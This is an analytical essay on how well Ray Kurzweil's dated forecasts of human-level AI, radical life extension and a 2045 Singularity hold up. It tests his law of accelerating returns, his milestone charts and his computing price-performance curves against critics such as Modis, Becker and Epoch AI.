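# Kurzweil-style forecasts of a technological utopia, and whether their confidence is warranted

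## What the forecasts promise and what critics object to

The American inventor and author Ray Kurzweil forecasts that machines will match human minds by 2029, that medicine will begin to extend life expectancy faster than people age at about the same time, and that people will merge with their computers by 2045. Other writers have forecast parts of this future, but Kurzweil has combined them into one dated sequence and defended it in a series of books since 1990. His forecasts belong to transhumanism, the view that people can and should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing and fixed intelligence.

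Kurzweil, born in New York in 1948, became known for his engineering work in pattern recognition. In 1976 he introduced a machine that scanned printed pages and read them aloud to blind people, and in 1984 his company released a synthesiser that imitated a grand piano. He holds the American National Medal of Technology. He has worked at Google since 2012, and the Indian newspaper Mint's *Quote of the day* gives his title there as Principal Researcher and AI Visionary.

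The forecasting grew out of the engineering. As Kurzweil explains in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he came to think in the 1970s that most inventions fail because of bad timing. So he began to model how fast processors, memory and other components were improving, and designed his products for the parts that would be on sale when they launched. That is a sound habit over a product cycle of a few years. In the books he applies it to decades, and in the end to the whole universe. His main claims are these:

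- By 2029, human-level AI, meaning AI able to do any intellectual task a person can do. Kurzweil told Science Friday, an American radio programme, that he first gave this date in 1999. He repeats it in a more recent podcast, quoted in TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction*.
- Around 2030, longevity escape velocity, the point at which medicine adds at least one year of remaining life expectancy per calendar year. Today it adds a few months, according to Switzer's *Legendary futurist predicts the 'end of ageing'* (2026), an article on an Australian finance site. In interviews in 2026 Kurzweil has put the date at 2032.
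- In the 2030s, nanobots: hypothetical robots small enough to travel through the capillaries into the brain and connect it to computers. He expects the connection to multiply human intelligence a millionfold by 2045, as the Romanian news agency reports in Mediafax's *„Profetul” singularității*.
- In 2045, the Singularity, when technological change becomes so fast that it breaks the continuity of human history.
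- After that, at no stated date, intelligence spreads out from Earth until it fills the universe.

The word "singularity" comes from mathematics, where it describes a quantity such as 1/x, which grows past every finite limit as x approaches zero. Kurzweil uses the word more loosely, since growth rates in his forecast stay finite and the curve would look vertical only to a person without enhancements. He also calls the coming epoch "neither utopian nor dystopian" and warns that it will amplify people's power to destroy. Still, he forecasts that people will live as long as they want and that machines will turn cheap raw materials into almost any product, which is most of what readers expect of a utopia.

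### A century of earlier versions

*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), a study of how people argue about the long-run future of technology, traces the idea to the American historian Henry Adams. In 1904 Adams generalised the doubling rate of coal extraction into a "Law of Acceleration", which he later extended to thought. By 1909 he expected progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" no later than 2025.

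The mathematician John von Neumann seems to have been the first to use the word "singularity" for this. In 1958 his colleague Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with him about technology "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue as before. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good proposed a more specific cause, a machine that surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build the first such machine before the century ended.

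In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom points out a gap in Good's argument. Designers make the easy improvements first, so each later one takes more effort. An intelligence explosion happens only if the machine's intelligence grows faster than the difficulty of the next step, and a feedback loop alone does not guarantee that.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the idea its modern form. In a 1983 article, which Fisher and Severini regard as the first published claim that the singularity is inevitable, he wrote that how it would come about "cannot yet be predicted" and was "not important". In 1993 he added the argument that nobody would hold back from building superhuman intelligence, because whoever built it first would gain so much. He wrote, "Within thirty years, we will have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence,"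 though elsewhere in the same paper he gave a range, saying he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

Meanwhile a small movement was turning such expectations into a way of life. Critical Posthumanism, a website on the history of these ideas, dates modern transhumanism to the Extropians, a group that formed around Max More in the late 1980s and early 1990s and took its name from the opposite of entropy. According to Philosophy for Life's *How did transhumanism become the religion of the super-rich?*, the Extropians wrote in their magazine that computers, AI and nanotechnology had brought humanity to a turning point, and that Extropians believed in personal and cultural growth.

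Most of these ideas existed before Kurzweil's best-known books. He added a timetable and justified it with the law of accelerating returns, which holds that evolution and technology speed up exponentially because each stage supplies the tools for the next. Bostrom notes that Kurzweil's version is more gradual than Vinge's, with steady acceleration and no overnight takeover by a self-improving machine. Bostrom also separates two claims that believers usually make together, though either could be true without the other: that the great change will be sudden and that it will come soon.

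### "Will", "is likely to" and "might"

Some critics hold that parts of the programme are impossible. The philosopher John Searle argued this about machine minds, and the chemist Richard Smalley about machines that assemble objects molecule by molecule. Another objection is that Kurzweil asserts his claims with more confidence than the evidence supports, and this stands even if Searle and Smalley are wrong.

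Bostrom, who shares many of these hopes, sees no law of nature that rules out a radically transformed humanity. He asks doubters whether they think the technologies will never be feasible, even in 200 or 10,000 years, or only that they won't come soon. That is a good question, but the distinction also matters for the forecasts, because someone can accept that medicine will control ageing one day without accepting that it will do so by 2030.

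Kurzweil states his forecasts with more certainty than Bostrom does. Kurzweil writes, "Our mortality will be in our own hands." Bostrom writes that if people learn to control the biochemistry of ageing, "healthy lifespan could be radically prolonged". In 2005 Kurzweil wrote, "We will have effective software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s." In *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, published the same year, Bostrom listed himself and Kurzweil among those with reasons to think that human-level AI "could happen within the first half of this century". Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence* (2014) is more confident than his 2005 paper but less confident than Kurzweil. In Fisher and Severini's summary of the book, human-level machine intelligence is likely by mid-century, and superintelligence might follow soon after.

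A forecaster's choice of verb determines how strong the claim is. "Will" leaves almost no room for failure. "Is likely to" means the odds are better than even, and a single miss does not refute it. "Might" means only that something is possible, so no outcome can prove it wrong, but it is not much use to anyone who has to plan. Hedging is not a virtue in itself, but it is a mistake to write "will" when the evidence supports only "might".

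Anna Sarosiek, a philosopher in Krakow, thinks Kurzweil still does this. *Ray Kurzweil's manifesto of technological utopia* (2025) is her review of his 2024 sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*. She picks out the heading "Diligent People Will Achieve Longevity Escape Velocity by Around 2030" and describes a dialogue in which an invented sceptic, Cassandra, asks Kurzweil whether he expects a neural net with the processing power to exceed all human capabilities by 2029. He answers, "Correct." Sarosiek writes that the exchange "stages optimism as certainty", and she finds no satisfactory explanation in the book for why earlier predictions came late.

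Kurzweil does hedge. "I don't guarantee immortality," he told Jefferson Public Radio (2025). Twenty years earlier, he had distinguished living as long as one wants from living forever, and had called ways around the speed of light "highly speculative". The "around" in "around 2030" is also a hedge. But most of his hedges concern what a claim means or its most remote consequences, and few concern whether a predicted development will arrive in the decade he names.

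Kurzweil replies that his critics are the ones who misjudge how confident to be. He argues that scientists are so absorbed in today's difficulties that they assume progress will continue at today's pace, when the pace is increasing. His best example is the human genome. In 1990, biochemists who had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of it wrongly doubted that the rest could be done in fifteen more years.

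But the same chapter contains an example in which correcting for straight-line thinking misled Kurzweil. At a conference in 2003, James Watson, the co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, guessed that in fifty years drugs would let people eat as much as they liked without gaining weight. Kurzweil countered that researchers had already done this in mice by blocking a single gene, and that drugs for people would be available in five to ten years. No such drug was available by 2015, and the most effective obesity drugs today work largely by making people eat less.

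### Inevitable or only probable

Fisher and Severini call people who expect AI to transform society "transformationalists". Strong transformationalists consider the change inevitable, and weak ones consider it probable. Kurzweil is a strong transformationalist, as was Vinge. Bostrom is a weak one because he thinks the change depends on present trends continuing and superintelligence being feasible, which he considers likely but not guaranteed. Some sceptics also extrapolate from trends but predict slower change, while others, such as the philosopher Margaret Boden, doubt that anyone can usefully forecast technology so far ahead.

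On their account, anyone who believes human-level AI is on the horizon has to defend three propositions: that machine intelligence is possible and people could recognise it, that history follows much the same pattern over very long periods, and that technology will go on growing exponentially. Anyone who calls the change inevitable has to be sure of all three.

Some arithmetic shows how demanding that is. Suppose someone gives each proposition a 90 per cent chance and treats them as independent. The chance that all three hold is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 per cent. To be 95 per cent sure of the whole, that person would have to be more than 98 per cent sure of each part. (If the propositions tend to stand or fall together, the penalty is smaller.)

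A defender of Kurzweil might object that Fisher and Severini give the third proposition a little too much weight, since slower growth would also eventually produce human-level AI, if it is possible at all. Exponential growth only makes it arrive sooner. The objection seems right, and it means that the forecast dates need the most support.

### Calibration and four questions

Forecasters judge confidence by calibration, which is how closely stated confidence matches results. Of the claims someone makes with 90 per cent confidence, about 90 per cent should come true. A person who makes twenty such claims and gets twelve right is overconfident, even if the twelve are impressive. Testing calibration takes a fair number of claims, because a single miss is compatible with 90 per cent confidence. It also takes percentages, and a forecast that something "will" happen does not give one, though it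 seems fair to read "will" as 90 per cent or more. The longevity campaigner Aubrey de Grey's forecast is easier to score because, according to Switzer, he gives about even odds of escape velocity by the mid-to-late 2030s.

Critics can be overconfident too. The physicist Theodore Modis, who has long argued that Kurzweil mistakes flattening curves for exponential ones, fitted a flattening curve to internet adoption in 2005 and expected use to level off at about 72 per cent. Fisher and Severini point out that it has reached about 92 per cent in the United States. Overconfidence on both sides is not a reason to give up forecasting. Bostrom argues that predictability is a matter of degree, and that even ruling out one scenario is some knowledge of the future.

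Kurzweil's claims are too different from one another for a single verdict. Four questions help to show how much confidence each has earned.

1. Is there a measured trend? Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, noticed in 1965 that the number of transistors on a chip was growing exponentially, and engineers have kept count ever since. Nobody can draw a similar curve for nanobots at work in human brains, because there are none to count.

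2. Is the mechanism known? A trend records how fast something has moved, and the mechanism gives a reason to expect it to keep moving. Even a mechanism worked out on paper may not yield a date. Bostrom knew of no published critique that had found a serious flaw in the engineer Eric Drexler's designs for molecular manufacturing, but he thought the difficulty and the time required "very difficult to settle in advance".

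3. Does the claim have a date and a test? Human-level AI by 2029 has a date and at least a rough test, the Turing test, in which a judge questions a computer and a person by text and tries to tell them apart. The Singularity has a date and no agreed test. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in July 2026 that "we are now in the singularity", nineteen years ahead of Kurzweil's date, and Kurzweil's definition contains no threshold that would show which of them is right.

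4. How did earlier versions fare? Adams's vertical line had not appeared by 2025, nor Good's machine by 2000. Vinge's thirty years ended in 2023, and anyone watching AI in 2026 may think him only a few years out. Kurzweil's own successes cluster in computing, according to Switzer, while his predictions about biology and medicine have tended to run early. He expected a computer to beat the best human chess players by 2000, and one did in 1997. That is a point in favour of his date for human-level AI, and much weaker support for his date for escape velocity.

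## The claim that all progress accelerates by one law

Kurzweil bases his predicted dates on the law of accelerating returns, which he means to cover bacteria, stone tools, printing presses and microchips. Fisher and Severini regard it as the most ambitious attempt to show that a technological transformation is inevitable and not merely likely. If the law holds, a forecaster can predict roughly when a technology will arrive without knowing how anyone will build it.

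### Better tools, bigger budgets and the next S-curve

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) traces the feedback between stages back to the first cells. DNA let early life record which designs had worked. Much later, a species with the ability to reason and opposable thumbs made tools, then used them to make better ones. Kurzweil considers technology a continuation of biological evolution, so he expects the same acceleration in both.

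Increased spending adds to the feedback. As computers become cheaper and more useful, companies spend more on improving them. Better tools and bigger budgets then both contribute to improvement, and Kurzweil concludes that the growth rate itself grows exponentially. Doubling times keep shrinking under this pattern, which is called double exponential growth.

Kurzweil also puts the argument into equations, in which W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers and V is the power of those computers. Power is proportional to knowledge, so V = aW. Knowledge grows at a rate proportional to power, so dW/dt = bV. Together these give dW/dt = abW, so both knowledge and power grow exponentially. If spending on computing also grows exponentially, the growth becomes double exponential.

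The algebra is correct, but it assumes that twice the computing power adds knowledge twice as fast, however much people already know. If discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out, so that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to W^p with p less than 1, growth is slower than exponential. With p = 1/2, knowledge eventually grows only as the square of the time elapsed. With p greater than 1, it reaches infinity in a finite time. Growth is exponential only if p is exactly 1, and the general idea of feedback gives no reason to expect that value.

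Kurzweil accepts that any one technology runs into limits. *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)* (Kurzweil, 2004) describes the life of a "paradigm", his word for a basic method of solving a problem, as an S-curve in which progress is slow at first, then explosive, and then levels off. As it levels off, investors put money into a replacement, which usually has a small market already. In the 1950s engineers shrank vacuum tubes until they could not make them any smaller and still hold the vacuum. By about 1960 transistors had a small market in portable radios, and they started a new S-curve.

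Kurzweil expects this "cascade of S-curves" to add up to one long exponential. He sees no early end to it because he considers the two resources that feed it "relatively unbounded". One is the stock of designs and tools that evolution has already built up. The other is the disorder in evolution's environment, which supplies new options through mutations in biology and through human ingenuity and shifting markets in technology.

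The transistor is an example of a replacement arriving on time, but Kurzweil needs evidence from a much longer stretch of history to show that one always will.

### The chart of milestones

The 2001 essay argues that major changes have taken less and less time. The first steps of life took billions of years, and the Cambrian explosion, when most animal body plans appeared, took tens of millions. *Homo sapiens* emerged over hundreds of thousands of years. Fire and the wheel took tens of thousands, and by the year 1000 a major technical change took only a century or two.

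In the 2005 book Kurzweil turns this into a chart that runs from the origin of life to the World Wide Web. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows how much time passed before the next one. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step multiplies the value by ten. On an ordinary scale, all of human history would be too close to the edge of the page to make out. He puts two billion years between the origin of life and the next milestone, and fourteen years between the personal computer and the Web. The points fall close to a straight line.

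Kurzweil answers the objection that he chose the events with a second chart, which combines fifteen lists of key events from sources that include the astronomer Carl Sagan, the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the American Museum of Natural History. The lists differ in their events and dates, which makes the line thicker, but it slopes the same way. His third chart uses 28 "canonical milestones" from Theodore Modis, the physicist whose internet forecast fell short. Modis had merged thirteen lists by grouping events that belonged together. Two of Kurzweil's fifteen lists are Modis's own, so at most thirteen are independent.

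### Twenty thousand years in a century

Kurzweil's most quoted forecast is that the twenty-first century will bring "on the order of twenty thousand years of progress" at the year 2000's rate. He bases this on his estimate that the rate of progress doubles every decade. He measures that rate by how quickly people take up new means of communication. A quarter of Americans had adopted the telephone after 35 years, radio after 31 and the Web after seven.

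If progress in 2000 runs at one year of progress per calendar year and the rate doubles every decade, it reaches 2 by 2010, 4 by 2020 and 1,024 by 2100. Counting each decade at its closing rate gives a total of 10 × (2 + 4 + ... + 1,024), or 20,460 years of progress. Counting each decade at its opening rate gives 10,230, and a rate that doubles smoothly gives about 14,800. Kurzweil's figure matches the closing-rate total, which overstates the smooth-doubling total by nearly 40 per cent.

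The same shortcut produces Kurzweil's claim that a century of progress will take only 25 years. He counts the first decade as 20 years of progress, the second as 40, and the next five years, at eight times the starting rate, as another 40. With smooth doubling, it would take about 30 years. Kurzweil used the 25-year figure to answer a Nobel laureate who thought self-replicating nanomachines were a hundred years off. He agreed that the work would take a century at the current rate, but expected the rate to rise.

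These corrections don't help anyone who finds the claim absurd, since 14,800 years of progress in a century is about as startling as 20,000. Either method supports Kurzweil's claim that this century will bring roughly a thousand times as much change as the last. He also expects nearly all of that change to come late. In a talk summarised in Long Now's *Ray Kurzweil*, he predicted 10,000 years' worth of change in the next 90 years and 20,000 in the next 100, so half of the total would come in the final decade.

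Still, part of the forecast covers a period that has already passed. Kurzweil (2020), in *celebrating*, a selection of his essays for the book's anniversary, repeats the 20,000-year figure and says that 25 years will bring four times the progress of the whole twentieth century. With smooth doubling, the years from 2000 to 2025 should have brought between four and five times as much. There is no agreed unit for checking this, but the twentieth century produced aeroplanes, antibiotics, nuclear weapons, computers and the discovery of DNA's structure, and it is hard to list achievements since then that are four times as impressive. Modis, in *The Singularity Myth*, criticises Kurzweil for neglecting precise definitions, and the criticism seems fair here.

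Princeton CITP's *How Much Progress?*, a short blog post, applies the claim to the past. Doubling every decade means growth of about 7 per cent a year. At that rate, people made as much progress between 1992 and 2002 as in the million years before. Kurzweil has an answer, because he also says that the acceleration itself is growing. If so, doubling took longer in the past, and earlier ages contributed more than a constant 7 per cent implies. But his 20,000-year figure assumes a constant doubling time, and he can't use a constant rate for the future and a changing one for the past. If doubling times keep shrinking, the figure should be higher.

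The historian Michael Bess makes a related but weaker objection. In the 2005 book, Kurzweil says the world will make twenty years of progress in fourteen years, and then another twenty in seven. Bess argues in *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity* that this soon becomes absurd if taken literally. If each step took half as long as the one before, infinitely many steps would fit into 28 years, and progress would become infinite in 2028. But Kurzweil gives only those two steps, and the times wouldn't keep halving if the rate of progress doubled every decade. The third step would take about four and a half years and the fourth about three and a half.

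### Why remembered history speeds up

The science writer Adam Becker (2025), in *Machines of Loving Grace*, suspects that the milestone chart reflects how people remember history. He borrows a game from the critic Chuck Klosterman in which players name a real person from each century, going backwards, without looking anything up. The nineteenth and eighteenth centuries are manageable, but most players get stuck around the fifteenth and can name only a few earlier people, such as Cleopatra or Hammurabi. Plenty happened in the seventh century, but people remember less of it because it was so long ago. Lists of great inventions thin out in the same way, so the gaps between entries get shorter towards the present whether or not invention sped up.

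Becker then notes that the chart leaves out gunpowder in ninth-century China, Newtonian physics, the germ theory of disease, the periodic table, the railway and the telegraph. He also finds almost nothing on it from outside Eurasia. Most of the biological milestones lie on the branch of evolution that leads to humans. A chart of beetle evolution would need different milestones, and there is no obvious reason they would cluster in the last few million years.

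He adds in a caption that the chart shows a countdown to the present on a logarithmic scale, not an exponential trend. This is easy to check against Modis's table of milestones. The table puts writing and the wheel 4,907 years before 2000, Greek democracy 2,437 years, the fall of Rome 1,440, the Renaissance 539, the Industrial Revolution 223, modern physics 100, and the transistor and the structure of DNA 50. Across the whole table, each milestone is on average a little less than half as far back as the one before.

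If growth were exponential, the gaps between milestones would halve over equal periods. On this chart they halve over shorter and shorter periods, reaching zero at the date from which the chart-maker counts back. Taken literally, the straight line implies infinitely many milestones just before 2000. A chart drawn in 1900 from the events people then remembered might well have shown a line pointing to 1900.

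Using fifteen lists doesn't solve this problem. It answers the charge that Kurzweil picked events to suit himself, and combining the lists averages out random disagreements. But modern authors compiled all of them, looking back from about the same point in time, and averaging doesn't remove any bias the lists share.

A better test uses something people can measure without deciding what was important. Becker's example is the top speed of a human being. For thousands of years, the fastest anyone could travel was on a galloping horse, at about 35 miles per hour. Trains matched that by 1830, and then came cars, aeroplanes and rockets, in a cascade of S-curves of just the kind Kurzweil describes. On 26 May 1969 the crew of Apollo 10 reached 24,816 miles per hour on the way back from the Moon. When Becker wrote, some 55 years later, no new technology had carried anyone faster.

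*review of kurzweil the singularity is near*, a post on the forum LessWrong, complains that many technologies have broken the law and that Kurzweil doesn't mention them. He could reply that his firmest claims concern information technologies, which don't include rockets. That is reasonable, but it makes the law much narrower, and the Cambrian explosion is little support for a law about information technology.

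History may still have accelerated. People surely invented more in the twentieth century than in any century of the Stone Age. But if the chart depends this much on what people remember, nobody can use it to work out a reliable rate of acceleration, which is needed to predict a date.

### The same milestones on an S-curve

Modis accepts the milestones but disputes the exponential curve drawn through them. He holds that the rate of natural growth is proportional both to the growth already achieved and to the growth still to come. Rabbits in a fenced field multiply quickly while grass is plentiful and slowly once it runs short. If X is the size of the population and M is the largest population the field can feed, then dX/dt is proportional to X × (M − X), and the solution is an S-curve.

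Early on, nobody can tell a curve that levels off at a ceiling from an exponential. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, calculates that when growth has reached 13 per cent of its ceiling, the matching exponential is only 15 per cent too high. The milestones are dated so roughly that a gap of that size could go unnoticed. So a record that looks exponential is equally compatible with a ceiling only about seven times the present level and with one a million times higher.

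Modis also has an answer to the cascade. In his view, a chain of small S-curves lies within a larger S-curve, which also levels off. Modis (2011), in *there will be no singularity extended*, adds that slow periods separate one curve from the next. One of his examples of an exponential that did not last is cumulative American oil production, which followed an exponential curve from 1859 to about 1951 and then fell below it. In 2018, shale drilling raised annual output above its 1970 peak. A new method did start a new curve, as Kurzweil would expect, but only after the lull of almost half a century that Modis would expect.

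Modis (2024), in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, fits an exponential and an S-curve to the 28 milestones. He assumes that all were equally important and that the complexity each added is inversely proportional to the time until the next. The exponential predicts new milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021. The S-curve predicts the next two in 2033 and 2078, with ever longer waits after that. By his count, none of the exponential's five milestones has appeared, and he concludes that the pace of change is at its peak and will soon decline.

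The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than it seems. Modis reports that the exponential and the S-curve fit about equally well except at the most recent point. His last three milestones date from 1900, 1950 and 1995. If the gaps had kept halving, the third would have come in about 1975, so the case for a slowdown depends heavily on one interval. He also decides what counts as a milestone, and he has seen nothing since 1995 to match the internet, DNA or nuclear energy. Many people in 2026 would add AI. There would still be four fewer milestones than the exponential predicts, and AI would have come several years earlier than the S-curve predicts.

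Modis set the ceilings in his internet forecast too low. His American limit failed, and the 2012 chapter also says that use in the European Union would not rise much above 67 per cent, but it has risen far above that. For the rest of the world, he expected growth from 18 to 33 per cent in ten years and then a pause, though he was sure that Africa, China and India would eventually go much higher. He mistook a slowdown for a limit, which is the opposite of Kurzweil's error of extending curves past the point where the data support them.

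### Harder ideas

Economists can test the feedback more directly by comparing research effort with the growth it produces. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues did this for the United States in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). As Becker reports, they found that research productivity, the economic growth obtained from a given amount of research, has fallen by a factor of more than forty since the 1930s. The economy kept growing because the country put exponentially more people and money into research. To keep income per person growing at a constant rate, it has to double its research effort every 13 years.

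This is good evidence for one half of Kurzweil's mechanism and against the other. Budgets grew exponentially, as he says they do, but each unit of effort achieved less and less, which is the case where p is less than 1. The two effects roughly cancelled out. American income per person has grown by about 2 per cent a year over the long run, doubling every 35 years, whereas Kurzweil says the rate of progress itself doubles every ten.

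A defender can rightly point out that national income is a poor measure of progress, because a free online encyclopaedia adds very little to it. But the missing value would have to be enormous to close a gap of this size.

A better reply is that research may not depend on people for much longer. Becker doubts that research effort can keep doubling, and he is probably right if the researchers are human. But in 2004 Kurzweil wrote that the acceleration would continue "when the technology itself takes full control of its own progression". If AI can do research, doubling the effort means buying more computers instead of training more scientists, which was not possible in the decades Bloom and his colleagues studied. However, this reply changes Kurzweil's claim. He presents acceleration as a regularity that has held since life began, but the reply makes it a forecast about what AI will do for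 research.

### Friday 13 November 2026

Becker recounts how, in 1960, a group at the University of Illinois led by Heinz von Foerster fitted a curve to estimates of world population over two thousand years. They found that population had grown faster than any exponential, because the growth rate rose as the population did. In their formula, population is almost exactly inversely proportional to the time left before 13 November 2026, so it doubles whenever the remaining time halves and becomes infinite on that date. This is the case in which p is greater than 1, and the curve has the same shape as the line on Kurzweil's chart.

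The researchers joked about their conclusion, predicting that their great-great-grandchildren would be "squeezed to death", but the fit itself was serious. It covered a far longer record than exists for computers, and a believable feedback loop could explain it, since more people produce more technology, which keeps more people alive.

The curve stopped matching the data almost at once. Annual population growth peaked at 2.2 per cent in 1963 and had fallen to 0.9 per cent by 2023. When the date arrived last month, a little over eight billion people were alive, and the United Nations expects the population to stop growing around 2080 at about ten billion. Modis counts this among his examples of societies bringing a runaway trend under control, and he thinks such control goes beyond government decisions. In most countries, parents simply began to have fewer children.

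## Computing power per dollar

World population stopped following its curve within a few years, but the price of computing has fallen exponentially for more than a century. This is the best-measured trend in Kurzweil's argument because anyone can look up what a machine cost and how fast it calculated, so the chart depends much less on what its maker remembers. People disagree about how steep the curve is and whether it is still getting steeper. Over 25 years, computing power grows about 34 million-fold if it doubles every year, but about 5,800-fold if it doubles every two years.

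### Why Kurzweil doesn't count transistors

Moore's law is about transistors, the electronic switches that make up a chip. In 1965 Moore predicted that the number of transistors on the most cost-effective chip would double every year, and in 1975 he changed this to every two years. He also noticed that the cost of each transistor was falling exponentially. The popular version, a doubling every 18 months, isn't his, but the venture capitalist Steve Jurvetson describes it as a blend of Moore's two predictions in *The Moore's Law Update for 128 Years* (2024).

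Kurzweil tracks price-performance, the computing speed that a fixed sum of money buys. He explained in 2001 that this measure captures many improvements that a transistor count misses, such as pipelining, in which a processor starts the next instruction before finishing the last. Price-performance also lets him compare modern chips with machines that had no transistors. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019, so he needed a measure that would still apply afterward.

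### The 49 machines

Kurzweil plotted how many instructions per second $1,000 bought, adjusted for inflation, for 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. They range from the electromechanical calculators used in early American censuses, through machines built from relays, vacuum tubes and individual transistors, to personal computers with integrated circuits. He used a logarithmic scale, on which steady exponential growth appears as a straight line.

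His points curved upwards. Price-performance doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2000. He concluded that growth was double exponential and fitted this formula:

log₁₀(calculations per second per $1,000) = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11

According to the formula, $1,000 bought one calculation every 28 hours in 1900 and about 2.5 billion per second in 2000. The doubling time on this curve falls from about four years in 1900 to 14 months in 2000, and to less than 11 months today.

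The engineer and blogger Dan Luu thinks Kurzweil produced the upward bend by choosing a convenient curve. In his account, Kurzweil took points from the silicon era, added a single much older one, and fitted what looks like a cubic. The old point pulls the left end of a cubic down, which forces the right end up, and Kurzweil then "rounds up" the result to something faster than exponential. This criticism may be fair to some of Kurzweil's charts, but not to this one, which includes machines from several decades before silicon. Other researchers have also found the bend. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, cite two studies in which computers improved faster than exponentially over long periods.

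Luu is more convincing about what engineers knew at the time. Around 2000, chip companies were racing to beat an industry roadmap, which briefly made progress look faster than exponential. Engineers expected this burst to end. They also expected to lose Dennard scaling, under which smaller transistors used proportionately less power, so chips could run faster without overheating. Luu recalls that undergraduate classes routinely taught this, but Kurzweil extended the curve without examining what was producing it.

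### What a dollar bought after 2000

Kurzweil reports in *The Singularity is Nearer* that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as when his 2005 book came out. If that figure is for 2023, where his new chart ends, computing power per dollar doubled every sixteen months, which matches the rate he gives elsewhere in the book. Over those 18 years, yearly doubling would have multiplied it by about 260,000, and his 2001 formula by about 220,000. By his own count, progress fell short of the formula by a factor of about twenty.

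The new chart covers 1939 to 2023, and Kurzweil describes its trend as a "roughly straight line" on a logarithmic scale, which means ordinary exponential growth. His figures still imply a slight acceleration. He says a dollar buys 1.6 trillion times as much computing as in 1959. Together with the 11,200-fold gain since 2005, this implies a doubling about every 20 months before 2005 and about every 16 months after. That acceleration is much weaker than the one he found in 2001.

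Kurzweil plots the best machine he can find at each date. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, instead divides the combined performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter by the inflation-adjusted amount spent on them. By this measure, price-performance grew by about 49 per cent a year from early 2023 to the end of 2025, doubling every 1.7 years. The 90 per cent confidence interval for the doubling time is 1.4 to 2.3 years, which excludes Kurzweil's figure of 11 months.

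Price-performance was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Blackwell, a new generation of Nvidia chips. Someone who measured only the second half of the period would think Kurzweil's yearly doubling had resumed.

Earlier studies found slower growth. In *Trends in GPU price-performance*, Epoch AI estimated that computing power per dollar doubled every 2.46 years for graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that now run most AI, and every 2.07 years for the GPUs used for machine learning. In *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year*, Rahman (2024) estimated growth of about 30% a year, which implies a doubling every 2.6 years.

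| Measurement | Doubling time | Growth if it lasted 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil's rate for about 2000 | 1 year | 34 million-fold |
| Kurzweil's update, best machines since 2005 | 16 months | 440,000-fold |
| Epoch AI, AI chips sold 2023–2025 | 1.7 years | 27,000-fold |
| Moore's revised rate for transistors | 2 years | 5,800-fold |
| Epoch AI, graphics processors | 2.46 years | 1,100-fold |

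All the measurements since 2005 fit an ordinary exponential better than Kurzweil's curve, and the shortfall has been growing. Epoch AI counts bit-operations, which are operations multiplied by the number of binary digits in each. If all the work uses short 8-bit numbers, which suit neural networks, $1,000 bought about 7 × 10^13 operations per second in early 2023 and 1.8 × 10^14 at the end of 2025. The 2001 formula was too high by a factor of about 170 at the first date and about 570 at the second. (Kurzweil's dollars were worth nearly twice as much as today's, which makes only a small difference to gaps of this size.)

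*Super-exponential versus exponential growth in compute price-performance*, a 2023 LessWrong post, argues for super-exponential growth. It argues that measurements over a few years capture only one flattening S-curve and miss the next one in Kurzweil's cascade. A plain exponential forecast made at any point in the past century would have been too low.

This argument could excuse almost any shortfall, because a new technology might always be about to arrive. But the post does make a testable forecast of something like a 1,000-fold improvement by 2030, compared with about tenfold on a plain exponential. By the end of 2025, Epoch AI's figure had risen 2.5-fold, so a 1,000-fold gain would require a further 400-fold increase in about five years.

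### A brain for $1,000

Kurzweil used the curve to predict when an ordinary computer would match the brain's computing power. He estimated that power at 2 × 10^16 calculations per second by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection. In the 2001 essay, he says that personal computers would reach this level around 2020, though his formula gives 2023.

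In 2005 Kurzweil thought 10^14 to 10^16 calculations per second would be enough to do what the brain's regions do, and that a detailed simulation would need up to 10^19. Computerwoche, a German computing magazine, lists his forecast that $1,000 would buy 10^16 calculations per second in 2020.

Computing power fell short of the forecast 10^16 operations per second for $1,000. The best of the five 2023 hardware options listed in the LessWrong post offered 1.3 × 10^14 for that price, even counting 8-bit operations. At the end of 2025, the average AI chip sold still provided less than one-fiftieth of the forecast amount per $1,000. If computing power per dollar doubles every 1.7 years, it will reach the forecast level in about 2035.

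The best hardware of 2023 passed 10^14, the bottom of Kurzweil's 2005 range for the brain. The hardware therefore arrived about three years later than he forecast if the brain needs 10^14, and will be about fifteen years late if it needs 10^16. In 2001 he argued that errors in the brain estimate hardly matter, because on his curve a factor of 100 shifts the date by only about six years. At the rate Epoch AI measured, the same error shifts it by about 11 years.

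*Machines of Loving Grace* judges the forecast more harshly. Becker says personal computers generally manage about a trillion operations per second, a hundredth of Kurzweil's lowest estimate. That seems to leave out graphics cards, since a $270 card in 2023 could do 21 trillion. Kurzweil did better with supercomputers. He expected them to match the brain by 2010, and Japan's K computer passed 10^16 calculations per second in 2011.

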